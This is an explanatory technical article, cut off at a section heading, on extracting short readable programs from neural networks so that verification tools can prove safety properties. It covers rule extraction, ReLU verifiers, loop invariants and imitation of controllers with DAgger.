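# Extracting Short Programs from Neural Networks for Formal Analysis

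## What it means to extract a program from a network

Program extraction is the search for a short, readable program that behaves like a trained neural network. The program may be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, a finite state machine or a few lines of Python. Researchers have looked for such programs since the late 1980s, at first to understand what a network had learned. A doctor can follow a tree of ten questions but not ten thousand numerical weights. A later motive, which matters most here, is to prove things about how a network behaves. Software-checking tools can often prove that a small program never gives a forbidden output, but they can rarely do that for a large network. If a program matches a network closely enough, a proof about the program may also provide some assurance about the network. The most ambitious version of this idea is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's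 2023 proposal for provably safe systems, which calls for machine-checked proofs that powerful AI meets human requirements.

### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. The formula consists of small units in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of earlier units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, writes the total for unit i as

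net_i = Σ_j w_ij · a_j + θ_i

where w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, a_j is the output of unit j, and θ_i is the bias. The output of a unit on a given input is its activation. Weights stay fixed once training is over; activations change with every input.

Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the error on a collection of examples. A single weight seldom means anything on its own. According to Craven, this is because the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, and because a single concept is often spread across the activations of many units.

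A plain layered network takes an input of fixed size. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a series of sensor readings, one item at a time. At each step it computes a new list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the old state and the new item, which makes it a little like a state machine. Whatever it retains from earlier items has to fit in that list. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, has the whole text so far available. In each layer, its attention heads compute how much each position should draw on each earlier one, so it is more like a series of lookups.

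Some networks control something, such as a car, a lift or a character in a game. The rule such a network uses to choose its next action is called its policy. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations and actions to the next action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by reward, without anyone supplying the correct action at each step.

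### The search for a program

Program synthesis is automatic search for a program that meets a specification. Often the specification is a handful of input-output examples, and the program must reproduce all of them. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (2024) contrasts this with synthesis that maximises a score such as accuracy, because a program that is right on every example may not exist. Extraction is nearly always of the scoring kind. For a network f, a program language L and a set of inputs X, the task is to find

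P* = the P in L that minimises D(P, f) + λ · length(P)

where D(P, f) is the share of inputs in X on which P and f give different outputs, and λ is a number that fixes how much disagreement one will tolerate to save a unit of length. Length may count rules, nodes of a tree or symbols. When outputs are numbers, such as a steering angle, a distance takes the place of D: Verma and colleagues add up the distance between the program's action and the network's action over a set of histories, and try shorter program templates first instead of charging an explicit price for length.

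One of Craven's examples is small enough to solve by hand. The network has five yes-or-no inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. Its output is 1 when the total exceeds zero and 0 otherwise. Three rules describe it exactly. The output is 1 if x1, x2 and x3 are all true; if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false; or if x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false. With X as all 32 possible inputs, and length as the number of rules, the best program depends on λ:

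| Program | Rules | Disagreements out of 32 | Cost at λ = 0.05 | Cost at λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| x1 and not x5 | 1 | 4 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| (x1 and x2 and not x5) or (x1 and x3 and not x5) | 2 | 2 | 0.163 | 0.263 |
| All three rules | 3 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.300 |

The search returns the exact program at the lower penalty, but at the higher one it returns a single rule that disagrees with the network on one input in eight. The program in the top row ignores its input and still matches the network 75% of the time, so an agreement figure means little without a trivial program's score for comparison.

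The choice of language matters as much as the choice of λ. Suppose L also allows conditions of the form "at least m of these n". Then the whole program fits on one line: x1, and at least two of x2, x3 and not-x5. Craven points out that a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes, because such a network has finitely many possible inputs. An exact program therefore always exists for these networks, but whether a short one exists can depend on the language.

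### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement, which most papers call fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same output. Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program, or the network, gives the right answer. The two are easy to confuse because a good network is usually right, so a program that copies it is usually right too. The example below compares two candidate programs for a network that is right on only six of ten inputs.

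| Input | Right answer | Network | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task accuracy | | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Agreement with network | | | 90% | 50% |

Program B performs the task better than Program A but describes the network poorly. Someone who wants to know what the network will do should study Program A, even though it performs the task badly.

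When the program and the network agree on an input, both are right or both are wrong, so their task accuracies can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. High agreement therefore ensures that the program is not much less accurate than the network. High accuracy in both guarantees much less about agreement, and the disagreements may well occur on the network's mistakes, which are the cases a safety analyst most wants to see. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rule lists from networks, emphasizes agreement on the network's own errors because people often use explanations to debug.

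### What a proof about the program is worth

If the earlier five-input network starts a machine when it outputs 1, and x5 is true whenever someone's hand is inside the machine, the property to prove is that the machine never starts when x5 is true. The two-rule program from the table agrees with the network on 30 of 32 inputs, about 94%. Both of its rules require x5 to be false, so proving the property for the program takes one line.

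In replacement, an engineer installs the program and discards the network. A proof about the program is most useful here, because the program is what actually runs. The proof still depends on assumptions about the world outside the program, such as that the sensor behind x5 works, and for a moving vehicle it needs a mathematical model of how the vehicle responds. The drawback is any loss in performance compared with the network. In this toy case, the program behaves differently from the network on two inputs.

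The engineer could also keep the network and add a guard, a verified check that forces the output to 0 whenever x5 is true. The proof then covers the network and guard together for any weights, so nobody has to show that a program resembles the network. It doesn't show that the network's other decisions are good. Real guards are also harder to build than this one. A car about to leave the road may have no safe action left, so a guard has to act while one remains. Working out when to act requires a model of the car and a proof that some region of states is safe to stay in.

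The engineer could also leave the network running and use the program only for analysis. The proof would then not cover the network, which still controls the machine. When x1, x2, x3 and x5 are true, the network's total is 6 + 4 + 4 − 4 − 9 = 1, which exceeds zero, so the machine starts with a hand inside it. The program and the network disagree on only two inputs, but on both the network violates the property just proved for the program. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 132 extraction methods, accepts an extracted program as a stand-in for the network provided that agreement is high. That seems reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but a proof requires agreement on every input in the declared domain, or at least a proven limit on how far the two can differ.

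### Querying the network or reading its weights

Some extraction methods feed the network inputs and fit a program to its outputs, without using its internals. Others use its weights and activations. The older literature calls the first approach pedagogical and the second decompositional; plainer names are behavioural and internal. Nearly half of the 132 methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed were behavioural.

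Behavioural extraction can use the same code on any kind of network, but it only provides information about the inputs it tests. Internal extraction can in principle determine what the network does on untested inputs, but each method works on only one kind of network and relies on structure that may not exist in the weights.

Both approaches were in use early. Saito and Nakano, whose 1988 method Craven describes as one of the first, searched through combinations of input conditions and tested each candidate rule by running the network. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 3^n candidate rules, since each input can appear as true, appear as false or be absent. Five inputs give 243 rules, and fifty give about 7 × 10^23. Saito and Nakano therefore capped the number of conditions in a rule and tried only combinations that occurred in the training data. Their test took only two runs of the network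 per rule, but it could accept wrong rules. The first run switched on the rule's positive conditions and left everything else off, and the second switched on the negated inputs as well. For example, if a network's output is 1 only when x1 is true and x2, x3 and x4 are all false, a search with a cap of two negated conditions could accept a rule that never mentions x4.

Stephen Gallant's test avoided this by following ranges of values through the network. For the rule "x1 and x2 true, x5 false" in the five-input example, the known inputs and the bias give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The unknown x3 adds between 0 and 4, and x4 adds nothing. The total therefore lies between 1 and 5, which is above zero and proves that the rule holds on every input it covers. Without the condition on x5, the range becomes −3 to 5, so the test rejects the rule. In networks with hidden layers, the method treats the hidden units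 as if they varied independently, so the ranges come out too wide and it rejects some rules that are true. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, narrowed the ranges with linear programming, which let him carry constraints backward from the outputs as well as forward. Craven notes that the independence assumption remained.

(*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) files Gallant's method under the behavioural ones. Since it needs the weights to compute the ranges, it belongs with the internal ones in the sense used here.)

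The early results were modest. Towell and Shavlik called rule extraction "extremely difficult" for networks of arbitrary design. They made the problem easier by building their networks from hand-written rules before training them.

### TREPAN and after

TREPAN, the best-known method of the 1990s, gave up certainty for wider applicability. Described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, it grows a decision tree that imitates a network purely by querying it. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as it goes deeper, because each question splits the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs at each node that satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data and uses the network's outputs as labels. In the experiments,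 it required at least 1,000 instances before choosing each question. A question could test whether at least m of n conditions held.

At each step, TREPAN expands the open node with the largest product of two estimates: the share of inputs that reach the node, and the share of those inputs on which the tree still disagrees with the network. Growth stops at a size limit, which serves as the length penalty. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 internal nodes and compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. The networks had at most one hidden layer, of up to 40 units.

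| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN agreement with network | Internal nodes, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

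The trees from TREPAN were smaller than C4.5's and more accurate on every task, although on promoters the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. So learning from a network can produce a better tree than learning from the raw data. On promoters, the tree is only 3 points less accurate than the network, yet it disagrees with it on 14.3% of the test examples. Since the task is yes-or-no, the network must be right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of examples, and the reverse on about 5.6%. These disagreements barely reduce the tree's accuracy as a classifier, but claims about the network based on the tree would be wrong for about one example in seven, even on ordinary test examples that were not chosen to expose differences.

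Work on internal methods also continued. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepRED, which extracts rules layer by layer from deep networks, and ECLAIRE, which makes that kind of extraction scale better. Another approach changes the network so that extraction requires less searching. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) pushes weights to whole numbers during training, so that suitable units compute connectives of a many-valued logic exactly and the formula can be read directly from the weights. On MONK-3, a small artificial benchmark, this produced a two-variable formula with 97.2% task accuracy. However, the method doesn't help with networks already trained in the usual way.

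Most of this work concerned classifiers for tabular data. Ciatto and colleagues report that they know of no extraction methods designed for reinforcement learning, but this overlooks Craven, who had applied TREPAN to a lift-control network by 1996. Programs for controllers became a separate research topic in 2018. That year, Verma and colleagues used a trained network to guide a search for readable driving policies, and another group published VIPER, which extracts decision trees from policies.

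In 2024 researchers also began to automate the extraction of general-purpose code from network internals, starting with MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies the idea to single attention heads in language models. The researchers test each program by substituting it for the head and measuring whether the rest of the model behaves as before, a test that was never applied to TREPAN's trees.

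## Why a short program is easier to prove things about

A proof that a network never gives a forbidden output has to cover every input in the declared domain, and there are usually infinitely many. Verification tools therefore divide the inputs into cases within which the network behaves simply, and check each case. A short program may have only a few dozen cases, whereas even a network of modest size can have far too many to check.

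### Counting the cases in a ReLU network

The standard example is a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is called on in the first case and off in the second. Once a solver fixes which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and a list of linear inequalities describes the inputs that produce this pattern of on and off units. Checking whether any of those inputs gives a forbidden output is then a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly.

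Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a running example with one input, two hidden units and an output that always equals the input. The formula ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) gives a network of this kind, and a solver can prove the equality in four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs in this case | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x > 0 | x |
| off | on | x < 0 | −(−x) = x |
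| off | off | x = 0 | 0 |
| on | on | none | |

The program "return x" does the same job and has one case.

A network with n units has up to 2^n on/off patterns. Fifty units allow about 10^15, which would take a solver some 36 years to check at a million cases a second. Small networks often have far fewer. If the fifty units form one layer and the network has two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, so there are at most 1,276 patterns. But the count rises steeply as inputs are added, and each further layer divides the regions again.

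Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on an input shows whether that input violates the property, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a violating input for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), illustrates the difficulty by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and solving it means determining whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the single unit ReLU(b − a − c) tests that clause, giving 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds. A few more units per variable rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU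 network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and solvers often do much better. Four of the competition's tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each. Reluplex postpones splitting the problem into cases. It lets a unit's output temporarily break the max(0, total) rule, repairs the violations one by one, and guesses "on" or "off" only for units where repair isn't enough. Earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, but Reluplex proved properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. These networks were prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. One property is that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

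### How far network verifiers reach

Today's leading tools follow ranges of values through the network, much as Gallant's rule test did. If a unit's total stays between 2 and 5 for every input being checked, the unit is always on and needs no split. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, replaces the ranges with linear upper and lower bounds, tightens them as much as possible, and splits into cases only when the bounds are too loose to settle the question. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, by proof or counterexample.

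| Networks | Parameters | Inputs the question covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded state space, two to six variables | 12 of 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels of an image | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to one image | 36 of 45 |
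| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel of one image | 123 of 200 |

Progress on ACAS Xu has been substantial. Some of the original questions took days to run or never finished, while the competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every question about a classifier with 138 million parameters, yet it left 77 of 200 open on transformers nearly two thousand times smaller. Attention involves curved functions and products that can't be split into on and off cases, so the tool's bounds are looser. The benchmark's designers had also removed the questions that a basic method could settle, so these 200 were the harder ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but there is some reason to doubt them. The designers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that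 the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten answers elsewhere that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, points out that verifiers are large programs with their own bugs and rounding errors. She favours having the verifier output a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

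Proofs about language models are further off. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, still predicts the same next word after tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. It relies on doubling an error estimate. The support for this factor of two is that sampling found no violations, so the result is strong testing rather than a proof.

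A verifier can work directly on a small network with a few meaningful inputs, so a proof doesn't require extraction. Verifiers struggle with attention, inputs of unlimited length, and questions about a whole domain rather than inputs close to one image, so extraction has more to offer in those cases.

### The same kind of question for a tree

A decision tree has one case per leaf. The questions on the path to a leaf define a region of inputs that all get the same output. A tree with 31 leaves therefore needs at most 31 linear checks, and when each question compares one input with a threshold, each check only compares ranges.

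*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a robot that steers by distance sensors. The robot must not choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the readings are slightly off. Suppose extraction has produced the tree below for such a robot. Distances are in metres, and the goal's bearing is in degrees, with negative values to the left.

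| Leaf | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ahead ≤ 0.6, right > 0.4 | turn right |
| 2 | ahead ≤ 0.6, right ≤ 0.4, left > 0.4 | turn left |
| 3 | ahead ≤ 0.6, right ≤ 0.4, left ≤ 0.4 | forward |
| 4 | ahead > 0.6, goal < −20 | turn left |
| 5 | ahead > 0.6, goal > 20 | turn right |
| 6 | ahead > 0.6, goal from −20 to 20 | forward |

The property to prove is that the robot never goes forward when the true distance ahead is at most 0.5, given a sensor error of at most 0.05. The forward reading is then at most 0.55. Only leaves 3 and 6 output "forward". Leaf 6 is safe because it requires a forward reading above 0.6. Leaf 3 violates the property because readings of 0.3 ahead and 0.2 on each side satisfy all its conditions, so the robot drives into the wall in a dead end.

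If the training data contained no dead ends, test data from the same source would probably contain none either, so the tree could score perfectly despite the fault. The check found the fault without any data. Once leaf 3 is changed to "turn left", only leaf 6 remains to be considered, and the property then holds for every combination of readings within the stated error. This repairs only the tree, so the original network may still go forward in a dead end.

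Trees are easy to check because their cases are already written out, but this can make them long. A tree that copied a network exactly might need even more leaves than the network has linear pieces. A tree can only approximate a slanted boundary, such as "left clearance greater than right clearance", with a staircase of threshold tests, and the staircase must be long to keep disagreement with the network small. Combining trees also makes the number of cases multiply again. If a program averages the outputs of ten trees with 31 leaves each, there are up to 31^10 combinations of leaves, about 8 × 10^14.

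### What loops add

The proof about the robot covers only one decision. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can pass such a test at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe, because small errors accumulate. Over twenty decisions, the six-leaf tree has up to 6^20 paths, more than the number of patterns in the fifty-unit network. Listing every case is impossible for a loop that runs for an unlimited time, so proofs about loops use induction.

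Take a program that reports whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, a property called its parity:

```
s = 0
for b in bits:
    s = s XOR b
return s
```

XOR flips s when b is 1 and leaves it unchanged when b is 0. Proving that the program is correct on strings of every length requires an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and that every step preserves. The invariant here is that after k bits, s equals the number of 1s so far, modulo 2.

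Before any bits arrive, the count is 0 and s is 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds after k bits. If the next bit is 0, neither s nor the count changes. If the next bit is 1, the count goes up by one, which switches it between even and odd, and s flips to match. The invariant therefore holds after k + 1 bits, and so after any number of bits.

A solver can confirm the step by checking four cases, two values of s with two values of b. Those four checks cover infinitely many strings. A person or a search procedure still has to find an invariant strong enough to prove the answer is right. "s is always 0 or 1" is also an invariant of this loop, but it is too weak to prove that.

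Tests of a recurrent network on the same task don't extend in this way. Consider a made-up network that stores parity as a number h, which starts at 1. Each 1 in the input multiplies h by −0.99, each 0 leaves it unchanged, and the network answers "odd" if h ends up below 0.1. It is right on every string of up to 229 bits. Testing it on all strings of up to 20 bits would take about two million runs, and it would pass them all. After 230 ones, however, h has shrunk to about 0.099, so the network answers "odd" even though the count is even.

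Induction can work on networks too. If a network with one hidden number, h, pushed it back to nearly 1 or −1 at every step, an engineer could take "h is above 0.5 for even counts and below −0.5 for odd ones" as the invariant and have a verifier check a single step. An invariant is much harder to find when a network has several hundred hidden numbers, each partly encoding several facts.

### Few cases, exact values, named variables

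Three features made these proofs easy, though people tend to credit the programs' shortness. The programs had few cases, their values were exact, and their variables had names that someone could use to state the property being proved. A program or network can have any one of these features without the others.

A linear classifier with ten thousand pixel weights gives a proof only one case to check, so linear programming can settle any linear question about it. But linear programming can't help prove that the classifier recognises pedestrians, because none of the variables represents "pedestrian".

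Exact values are also not enough to make a network easy to verify. In the traffic-sign networks from the competition, nearly every weight is +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of the remaining nine. Exact values do remove rounding problems. Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, while a running network adds rounded ones, and the total can depend on the order of addition. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both counted as correct. The organisers tightened the rule for 2026, but they concede that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. The parity loop involves no rounding, and neither does a tree that only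 compares readings with thresholds.

Networks can also have named variables. ACAS Xu networks receive quantities such as the speed and course of the aircraft, so an engineer can write "the intruder is far away" as a range of inputs. Such conditions are harder to write for text. One competition benchmark turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and draws a box around the lists for reworded versions of it. The task is to determine whether a small network gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases. The proofs were easy to get, but it is hard to state in English what they guarantee, because almost every point in such a box corresponds to no sentence, and the box could also contain a sentence with a different meaning.

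Extraction can name quantities inside the computation, such as the bit s in the parity loop, and stating an invariant requires such names. But extraction can't do much about the inputs, so a program extracted from an image classifier still starts from pixels. Anyone who names an internal variable `pedestrian` still has to show that it is true when a pedestrian is there.

### Short programs that resist proof

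If length alone settled the matter, this program would be easy:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    else:         n = 3 * n + 1
```

Starting from 27, the program takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. Computers have tried every starting number up to about 10^20, and the program has always stopped. Whether it stops for every positive whole number is the Collatz problem, open since the 1930s. Although the program has only one variable, exact values and two branches, nobody has proved that it always stops, because nobody has found a quantity that reliably shrinks as the loop runs.

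Rice's theorem is more general. It covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as "never opens the valve". No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has such a property. Given any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve exactly when P finishes (assuming that P can't open it itself), so a perfect valve-checker would also decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and the parity loop was easy to prove things about. The theorem also doesn't apply to decision trees or finite state machines, because neither language can express "first run an arbitrary program P".

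One might hope that banning endless loops would be enough. Ciphers show that it isn't. A standard cipher such as AES fits in a few pages of code, always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and handles only exact bits. Yet the question "does any key turn this message into that coded one?" ranges over 2^128 keys in the smallest version, and no published method is much faster than trying them. A designer who wanted to defeat verification could exploit this in one line:

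```
if scramble(x) == c: open_valve()
```

A reader sees the danger at once, but no tool may be able to determine whether any x triggers it.

The restriction on the language matters as much as the program's length. A tree with 10,000 leaves can be checked quickly even though it is too large for a person to read, while no one has proved that the Collatz program, which is only a few lines long, halts on every input. A length penalty in the search favors programs that people can read, but it doesn't ensure that they are easy to prove things about.

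### The specification comes from outside

A proof also needs a statement to prove, and extraction doesn't supply one. Suppose a network trained on parity ignores the first bit. A faithful extraction produces a loop that ignores it too, and it is easy to prove that this loop computes the parity of the remaining bits. Only someone who knows what the network was meant to compute can tell that this is a fault. In the robot example, nothing in the extracted tree indicated that dead ends matter.

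Researchers often fall back on robustness because it is easy to write down without knowing what the outputs mean. Komendantskaya gives the usual form. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if, for every x,

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. In words, a small change to the input makes only a small change to the output. A network that is confidently wrong about an image can satisfy this perfectly.

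Her example of a fuller specification is that a car must not hit the one in front. The network receives the gap and the relative speed, scaled to numbers between −1 and 1. A complete proof has to show that the network brakes when it should, that this still holds after converting the scaled numbers back to physical ones, and that such braking prevents a collision under the equations of motion. Replacing the network with a short program would make the braking rule easier to verify, but the conversion and the car's motion would still need the same proofs.

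Reading an extracted program can suggest properties to specify. For example, an engineer who sees leaf 3 may think of dead ends for the first time.

### Choosing a language

| Language | What it expresses well | What it can't express, or only at length | Proof tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Decisions by threshold on a fixed list of inputs | Slanted boundaries, memory | Range check for each leaf |
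| Piecewise-linear rules | A separate linear formula for each region, such as steering in proportion to error | Curved control laws, memory | Linear programming or an SMT solver |
| Finite state machines | Bounded memory over inputs of any length | Unlimited counting, such as matching brackets to any depth | Model checker |
| RASP dialects | Look-ups over a sequence, and in some dialects counts | Varies by dialect, and some exclude parity | Temporal-logic tools for look-ups; SMT solver with induction for counts |
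| Restricted attention rules | Which earlier positions one attention head draws on | What the rest of the model does | SMT solver over a declared set of prompts |
| Unrestricted Python | Anything computable | Nothing | Proofs with hand-written invariants; no tool handles every program |

A ReLU network is a compressed set of piecewise-linear rules. If the rules are written out as a list of regions, checking them takes one linear problem per region, just as it takes one per leaf of a decision tree. When the program needs memory, a finite state machine is the natural choice. The parity loop, for example, is a machine with two states. A model checker explores every possible run of the machine alongside a second machine that encodes the specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that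 must never enter the conference room while the room is busy. The checker either confirms that this holds in every run or returns a run that breaks it. With 50 program states and 3 specification states, it has at most 150 combinations to visit. The method scales poorly to many machines, since ten 50-state machines running side by side have up to 50^10 joint states.

RASP and its dialects suit transformers because their operations mirror what attention does, but the dialects differ considerably in what they can express. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a theorem that transformers with masked hard attention, in which each head draws on a single position, recognise exactly the star-free languages. This class of patterns excludes parity, so a dialect restricted to match these transformers can't express the four-line loop above, however long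 the program. Dialects that can count express more but are harder to verify over inputs of unlimited length.

A narrower option is to describe single attention heads with rules simple enough for an SMT solver. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this for a small GPT-2 circuit that closes quotation marks. It replaces selected heads with synthesised programs and verifies the circuit over a declared set of 1,280 prompts. The proof covers only that circuit on those prompts, and verifying whole language models is outside the paper's scope.

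Python is attractive because it can express whatever the network has learned and language models write it fluently. But whether a proof succeeds then depends on the particular program. In one successful case, researchers used Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, to prove the correctness of a binary adder extracted from a recurrent network. A compromise is to accept only Python with fixed-length loops and fixed-size integers. A solver could then answer any question about the program by trying every input, although this may take too long to finish in practice.

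## Fitting a program to a controller's behaviour

A controller's mistakes affect its later inputs. For example, a car that steers slightly too far left gets its next sensor readings from further left. Extracting a program from a controller is harder than the 1990s work on tabular data because the program's own errors determine which inputs it will face. With tabular data, such as medical test results, a classifier's wrong answer for one patient has no effect on the next patient's results.

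### Why copying recorded actions fails

The simplest way to imitate a network that drives a car is to run it, record each state (the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed) with the network's action, and fit a program to the recordings. The program can match the recordings almost perfectly and still crash. If the network keeps the car within 20 centimetres of the centre line, the recordings contain no states in which the car is a metre off the line. Sooner or later the program makes a small error and the car drifts towards such a state, where the recordings don't determine what the program does, so its next error is likely to be worse.

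Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measured the effect in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. They fitted a linear steering rule to a person's laps, which raises the same problem as copying a controller, and counted the rule's falls. More laps didn't help, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., they copied a planning algorithm that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position missing from its data, and stayed there.

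There is a limit on the damage, though a weak one. Let each step of a run cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for each step spent off the road. Let T be the number of steps and ε the average share of the network's own states in which the program picks a different action. Then

cost of program ≤ cost of network + T²ε

Until the first disagreement, the program's run matches the network's. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run of T steps is at most Tε, and after it the program might fail at up to T steps. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε. For a run of 1,000 steps and 99.9% agreement, the bound is 1,000 failures, or one at every step, so it guarantees nothing.

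The quadratic growth can occur. If a program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a fatal error at each step, and every step after the error costs 1, its expected cost is about 48 over 1,000 steps and about 187 over 2,000 steps, nearly four times as much.

### Querying the network where the program goes

The remedy in Ross and colleagues' paper is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Applied to a network, it works as follows:

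1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a program to the records.
3. Run the program and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the network for the action it would have taken in each of those states, and add these pairs to the dataset.
5. Fit a new program to the whole dataset and go back to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the program that does best in validation.

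If an early program drifts a metre off the line, the next dataset contains that state and the network's correction. A network is better suited than a person to providing these corrections because it can label a million states overnight.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track under the steering rule, while with an earlier iterative method it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, the early programs were stuck in one place for so long that they filled the dataset with near-copies of one situation. Letting the planner take over some steps in the early rounds raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

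The improvement also shows in the theory. Let ε now be the share of disagreements in the states that the program itself visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. Then

cost of program ≤ cost of network + uTε

This bound comes from taking a run that the network controls throughout and replacing the network with the program one step at a time, earliest first. Each replacement adds at most u to the cost, and only if the program disagrees with the network at that step. Over T steps, the total increase is at most uTε. With 1,000 steps, 99.9% agreement and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 5, compared with 1,000 under the other bound.

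This improvement depends on u being small, which means the network must be able to recover from the program's mistakes. If the road runs along a cliff, one wrong action can lead to failure on all the remaining steps. Then u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also can't reduce ε below what the program language allows. A tree with three leaves may disagree with a complicated network on a fifth of the states, however many rounds DAgger runs.

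The guarantee that DAgger will find a good program also requires a convex measure of error, meaning roughly that the error of a blend of two candidates is never greater than the average of their errors. This condition holds for linear rules with suitable error measures. It fails for decision trees, so the guarantee does not apply to them, though DAgger is still a sensible procedure.

### Weighting the states where mistakes are costly

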